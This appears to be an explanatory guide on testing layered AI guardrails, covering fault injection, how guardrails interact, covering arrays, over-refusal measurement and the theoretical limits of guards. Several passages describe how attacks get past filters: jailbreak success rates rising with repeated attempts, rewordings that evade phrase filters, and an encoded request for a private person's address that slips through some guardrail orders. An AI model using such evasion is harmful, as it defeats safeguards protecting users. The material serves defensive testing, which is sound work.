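| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Shadowed permit: another permit already covers everything it allows | "Permit refunds under 50 euros" makes "permit refunds under 30 euros to long-standing customers" superfluous |
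| Impossible condition: no request can satisfy the rule | "Permit refunds that are under 50 euros and over 100 euros" |
| Forbid override: a forbid cancels everything a permit allows | "Forbid refunds to gift cards" cancels "permit gift-card refunds under 20 euros" |
| Complete denial: nobody can perform a certain action | The shop has a tool for cancelling orders, but no rule permits its use |

*SymCert* explains how such an analysis can cover every possible request. The software translates the rules into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that makes a given formula true. To check whether the rules deny everything, for instance, the solver searches for any request they would allow. If it finds one, the software converts the solution into a concrete request that the developer can try, such as a 40-euro refund for Maria Lund. If no solution exists, the rules deny every request.

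The analysis is most useful when someone edits the rules. According to *Policy create and update*, AWS's service for controlling agents can check a new or changed rule together with all the existing ones. This catches contradictions that a review of the new rule alone would miss.

A finding isn't always an error. The shop may have forbidden gift-card refunds on purpose after a wave of fraud. The software also can't detect that someone typed 500 euros instead of 50, because either amount makes a consistent rule.

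AWS also has a log-only mode, which records what the rules would have decided without enforcing it, so a team can try out a new rule on real traffic. However, the log can be misleading about interactions. If the rule would have blocked an agent's first action, the log still records what the agent did after that action succeeded. If the rule had been enforced, the agent would have received a refusal and perhaps tried something else, so the later entries describe events that would never have happened.

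### Making guardrails fail on purpose

A company can cause a guardrail failure in a test system instead of waiting, possibly for months, for a guard model to time out at the wrong moment. The tester replaces one guardrail with a small program that returns a chosen fault, then checks that the stack fails open or closed, as its documented setting specifies.

| Fault | What the substitute does | Mistakes to look for |
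|---|---|---|
| Time-out | Waits longer than the limit, then returns "block" | The stack also loses the masked text that arrived in the same response |
| Refusal | Returns a polite refusal to judge the text | The software records "nothing found" |
| Malformed verdict | Returns half a record or an unknown word | The software keeps asking until the time runs out |

Trying three faults in each of seven guardrails takes only 21 tests. Each test should be run with a harmless request, to check whether customers can still use the product, and with a harmful one, to check whether the product is still protected.

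Some failures need two faults. Suppose the fraud classifier returns a malformed verdict, so the software queries it again and uses up most of the time allowed for the whole request. If the abuse filter is also slightly slow, it times out and fails open. Either fault alone would have been harmless. There are 189 ways to combine two faults in different guardrails, and a program can run all of them overnight. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, mention earlier work that tested combinations of possible faults in web services to find failures that no single fault causes.

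Fault injection shows what happens when a guardrail fails, but the team needs records from the live product to estimate how often it will fail.

### Which stacks to compare

Once the simple faults are gone, a team can measure how well the guardrails work together. A reasonable plan is to test the model with no guardrail, with each guardrail alone, with each pair, with the full stack, and with the full stack minus one guardrail at a time. For seven guardrails, this means testing 37 of the 128 possible combinations. For four, the plan covers all 16 combinations.

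Testing the stack with one guardrail removed shows how much that guardrail adds to the others, which can differ from how much it stops alone. A filter may stop half of all attacks alone, yet removing it from the full stack may change nothing, either because the other guardrails catch the same attacks or because something prevents the filter from acting. Conversely, a decoder that turns encoded messages into plain text stops nothing alone, but without it the filters would miss every encoded message.

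*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Maiorano built small servers that imitate a language model, gave them different protections, and counted the weaknesses that an automated scanner found. There were 40 with no protection, 25 with a filter for suspicious phrases, 6 with limits on usage, and none with every protection switched on. The full stack included a scrubber, which removes passwords and personal data from responses, but leaks of sensitive data had already fallen from nine to zero on the server with only usage limits. Its rate limit cut off the scanner before the step that would have caused a leak, so a slower attacker could presumably still have obtained the data.

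The same server recorded no successful jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), although it had no filter against them. A tester should therefore confirm that each attack ran to the end before counting it as blocked.

Testers should also make the same number of attempts per request against every stack. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) count a harmful request as successful if any of a fixed number of attempts works. On the open model Vicuna, undisguised harmful requests succeeded 58% of the time with five attempts and 98% with 80. If a team made 80 attempts per request on the undefended model and five on the protected one, even a guardrail that did nothing would appear to help.

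Reusing random numbers across attacks can also distort the results. In an earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same sequence of random numbers for automated attacks on different guardrails. When neither of two guardrails affected the search, the attacks on them were identical, so the guardrails appeared to fail together. They later gave each search its own random numbers.

Testers can detect differences between stacks more easily by sending the same requests through each one and comparing the results request by request. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared Vicuna with and without the voting step, the 95% confidence intervals for the attack success rate overlapped slightly. The paired results were much clearer. Of the 300 attempts, 43 succeeded only without the voting step and 15 only with it. Chance would produce a difference that large about three times in 10,000.

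### An example with 1,000 harmful prompts

Suppose the shop tests two guardrails, A and B, with these results:

| Guardrails | Successful attacks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| A | 350 |
| B | 280 |
| A and B | 210 |

A lets through half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and B lets through 40%. If each did equally well in the other's presence, the number of successful attacks would be

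700 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 140.

B stops 60% of the attacks when it works alone but only 40% of those that get past A. As a result, the stack let through 210 attacks, 70 more than it would have if B had still stopped 60%.

Many statistics courses teach another way to measure an interaction, the additive contrast. It compares the number of attacks B stops alone, 420, with the number it stops once A is in place, 140:

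700 − 350 − 280 + 210 = 280.

It is tempting to conclude that any result other than zero reveals an interaction. But if the guardrails had acted independently and let through 140 attacks, the contrast would still have been

700 − 350 − 280 + 140 = 210.

The additive contrast would be zero only if B stopped 420 attacks, but A leaves only 350. The contrast is positive whenever two guardrails act independently and each stops some attacks, because A leaves fewer attacks for B to stop.

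A ratio avoids this problem. Dividing the observed number by the number expected from independent action gives

R = (210 × 700) / (350 × 280) = 1.5.

A value of 1 means independent action. Some statistical programs use odds instead, where the odds of success are the successful attacks divided by the failed ones. That scale has the same problem as the additive one:

| Scale | If A and B act independently | Observed |
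|---|---|---|
| Additive contrast | 210 | 280 |
| Ratio of success rates | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ratio of odds | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The team has to choose the scale before it looks at the results, because different scales can support opposite conclusions. If the stack had let through only 100 attacks, the ratio would be 0.71, meaning the guardrails worked better together than independent ones would. The additive contrast would be 170, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence that they interfered with each other. The ratio is better for testing whether a guardrail stays as effective when it runs behind another. To decide whether B is worth its price, the shop needs only the number of additional attacks it stops, which is 140.

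The ratio also needs a margin of error. If each stack received a different random sample of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of its natural logarithm is approximately

√(1/700 + 1/350 + 1/280 + 1/210 − 4/1000) = 0.093.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.18, and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval from 1.25 to 1.80, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If all four stacks received the same prompts, this interval is usually too wide. The team can instead draw 1,000 prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's four results together, and recalculate the ratio. After repeating this a few thousand times, the team can use the middle 95% of the ratios as the interval.

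Both methods assume that the prompts are unrelated. Ten rewordings of each of 100 requests give less precise success rates than 1,000 unrelated requests. If the rewordings of each request were as strongly correlated as Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated attacks (0.62), each success rate would be only about as precise as one from 150 unrelated requests.

Testing many pairs creates false alarms too. Seven guardrails form 21 pairs, so on average about one of the 95% intervals would exclude 1 even if every pair acted independently. A team should test any suspicious pair again on new prompts.

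Even a reliable ratio of 1.5 doesn't prove an interaction effect, because A and B may miss the same prompts. To check, the team counts the prompts that got past both A and B when each was tested alone. If those are the same 210 that got past the stack, shared misses explain the result. If there are only 140, at least 70 prompts got past the stack even though A or B had stopped them when tested alone. Each test needs several runs to account for chance variation.

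### Covering the combinations

A team that can't test 37 stacks can use a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any small group of settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the method using a word processor with ten font options, such as bold and italic, that can each be on or off. Testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests, but 13 are enough to include all eight on-off patterns of any three options.

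The smallest useful array has three guardrails and four tests:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four possible patterns. For seven guardrails, six well-chosen tests cover all four patterns for each of the 21 pairs. The number of tests avoided grows quickly as guardrails are added, because the number needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of guardrails.

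The method works for ordinary software because most failures depend on only a few settings. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues cite, 67% of the failures depended on a single setting, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, researchers have never found a failure that needed more than six. Testing only pairs is still risky because, according to the manual, it may miss 10% to 40% of the faults or more.

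Guardrails are harder to test than font options. The table above has no test with all three guardrails on, which is the stack customers will use, so the team has to add one. A faulty program also usually fails every time the bad combination is switched on, while two guardrails may interact on only 3% of prompts. A single run can easily miss the problem, so each test needs hundreds of prompts.

A covering array can also make coverage look better than it is. If A blocks nearly every test prompt and the stack stops at the first block, B hardly ever runs, even in tests where both are on, so the team should count how often each pair of guardrails handled the same request. And in a six-test array for seven guardrails, a bad result may involve half a dozen pairs, so finding the one responsible takes further tests.

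Luo and Han reduce the number of combinations differently. They first measure how much each defence reduces the quality of ordinary answers and discard the worst. They then test the rest against attacks and combine only the best from each stage of the stack. This method is practical with 15 defences, but it can discard a guardrail that helps mainly in combination with others, such as the decoder.

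### Covering the orders

Seven guardrails can run in 5,040 orders. If the team tests one order and then its reverse, those two tests cover every pair of guardrails in both orders.

Pairwise tests can still miss an interaction that involves three guardrails. Suppose a user encodes a request for a private person's home address. The stack has a decoder, a step that masks names, and a location filter that blocks requests about named private individuals.

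| Order | What the filter reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, mask, filter | A placeholder | Allow |
| Filter, mask, decode | Encoded text | Allow |
| Decode, filter, mask | The name | Block |
| Mask, decode, filter | The name | Block |
| Mask, filter, decode | Encoded text | Allow |
| Filter, decode, mask | Encoded text | Allow |

The first two rows show an order and its reverse. Both return "allow", so a tester who ran only those two might conclude that order doesn't matter, although two other orders block the request.

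A sequence covering array solves this with a set of tests that includes every order of any three steps, with other steps allowed in between. In the arrays from NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, seven steps need 12 tests to cover all orders of three and 50 to cover all orders of four. The program that builds the arrays generates many random orders, keeps the one that covers the most new sequences, adds its reverse, and repeats.

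Kuhn and colleagues used a 12-test array on a computer system with several attached devices. The tests found several errors that no order of two steps could explain. The researchers had to change six of the 12 orders because those would have run a scan before opening the scanning program. Guardrails have similar constraints, since an output filter can't run before the model. If four of the seven work on inputs and three on outputs, only 24 × 6 = 144 orders are possible, and the team can build a separate array for each group.

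Most companies will never use most of these orders. If the order is fixed, the team can test that order thoroughly and try others only when considering a change.

### Harmless prompts and later changes

Each stack that receives harmful prompts should also receive harmless ones, as the seven-layer stack that refused 23 harmless prompts no single guardrail had refused shows. The same ratio works here, with answered prompts in place of successful attacks. Suppose the model alone answers 960 of 1,000 harmless prompts, 930 with A and 940 with B. Independent action predicts

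960 × (930/960) × (940/960) = 911.

If the stack answers only 850, the two guardrails together refuse about 60 more customers than expected.

The harmless set needs ordinary requests as well as ones that look dangerous. Ordinary requests show how many customers will have trouble, and risky-looking ones reveal weaknesses that would otherwise take a huge sample to find. If a stack refuses none of 1,000 ordinary requests, the true refusal rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. Counting refusals also misses answers that have become worse, perhaps because a masking step removed a name the model needed. Luo and Han therefore have another language model compare the answers to normal questions with a reference model's.

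A fixed set of harmful prompts becomes less useful as developers tune their filters to it. When Maiorano had a language model reword his attacks, the share that his phrase filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for attempts to extract hidden instructions. A team should hide some prompts from the developers and add new rewordings for each round of tests.

Any change of model, threshold or order can invalidate earlier results, but some components are more sensitive than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, three of the five checks that could block a prompt had the same block rates with both main models. The middle-layer probe, which reads the model's internal activity, blocked none of the first search's prompts on Vicuna but 49% on Llama-2. After a change of model, a team can reuse its separate test results for filters that read only the prompt, but it has to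 retest probes, output filters and the full stack.

In a stack with selective review, a filter's threshold also determines how many answers a later filter checks, so adjusting it could cause the output filter to let through more harmful answers even though nobody has changed that filter. For a change in filter order, the property tests and a comparison of one order with its reverse are an easy place to start.

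Updates to the underlying software can also change test results. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memory, ran 5,040 tests of nine models with six defences and with none. It repeated every condition 40 times under settings meant to make the results reproducible. Yet the same model and prompts could give the opposite result after a restart or with another version of the program that runs the models, and some results did not recur in a later environment. The 40 repetitions couldn't reveal this because they all used the same continuously running program. It is therefore worth restarting the system between some repetitions and recording the version of every component.

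### What testing cannot establish

If a stack misses none of 3,000 unrelated test prompts, the result supports the claim that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. The result doesn't show that the stack will stop an attacker who keeps trying new methods, and no number of successful tests can prove that a guardrail never makes a mistake.

Computer science also sets a limit that applies however large the test is. In the preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. They assume that the model could produce any finite text. A perfect guard then exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a text breaks it.

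If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, anyone can use it to decide whether a given text is forbidden. They search the model's possible prompts and random choices for a combination that produces the text, then check the guard's output.

A ban on listed phrases is decidable because a program can search for them, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action. A program might run harmlessly for a million years before deleting a file. Every guard enforcing a ban on harmful programs therefore makes infinitely many mistakes. If there were only finitely many, a developer could list them as exceptions and obtain a perfect guard, which the proof rules out. A stack that returns "allow" or "block" is also a guard, so adding layers doesn't remove the limit.

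Amer and colleagues also prove that, if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no single algorithm can examine the code of every possible guard and correctly determine whether it blocks them all. Developers can still prove that particular guards, such as a simple phrase filter, block every forbidden text.

These results have less bearing on real products than they might seem to. Real models stop at some maximum length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can also make them extremely rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of permitted outputs as one likes, but that guard may be hard to find.

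A low average error offers little comfort against a determined attacker. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, a share σ of their attempts succeeds, and each success costs at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ.

Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of those attacks succeed, and each successful one costs the shop 10,000 euros. The expected loss is 50,000 euros per million requests, even if the guardrails make almost no mistakes with ordinary customers.

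Exact control is sometimes possible if the policy concerns actions instead of text. A permission check that receives every refund before the shop pays it, and can block any of them, can enforce a 50-euro limit perfectly without predicting what the assistant will do. It can't enforce "no refunds to dishonest customers" this way, because the payment order doesn't show whether a customer is dishonest. And if the policy forbids sending a certain kind of message, the check still has to evaluate the text.

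Amer and colleagues recommend that policies about meaning or effects specify a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and a given attacker. The shop could require that its stack let through at most one in 1,000 fraudulent requests from ordinary traffic, and at most 5% of harmful requests when an attacker has 80 attempts at each. It would also name the employee who reviews the failures and can suspend the assistant. A team can test these limits, but not a promise that the assistant will never help a fraudster.
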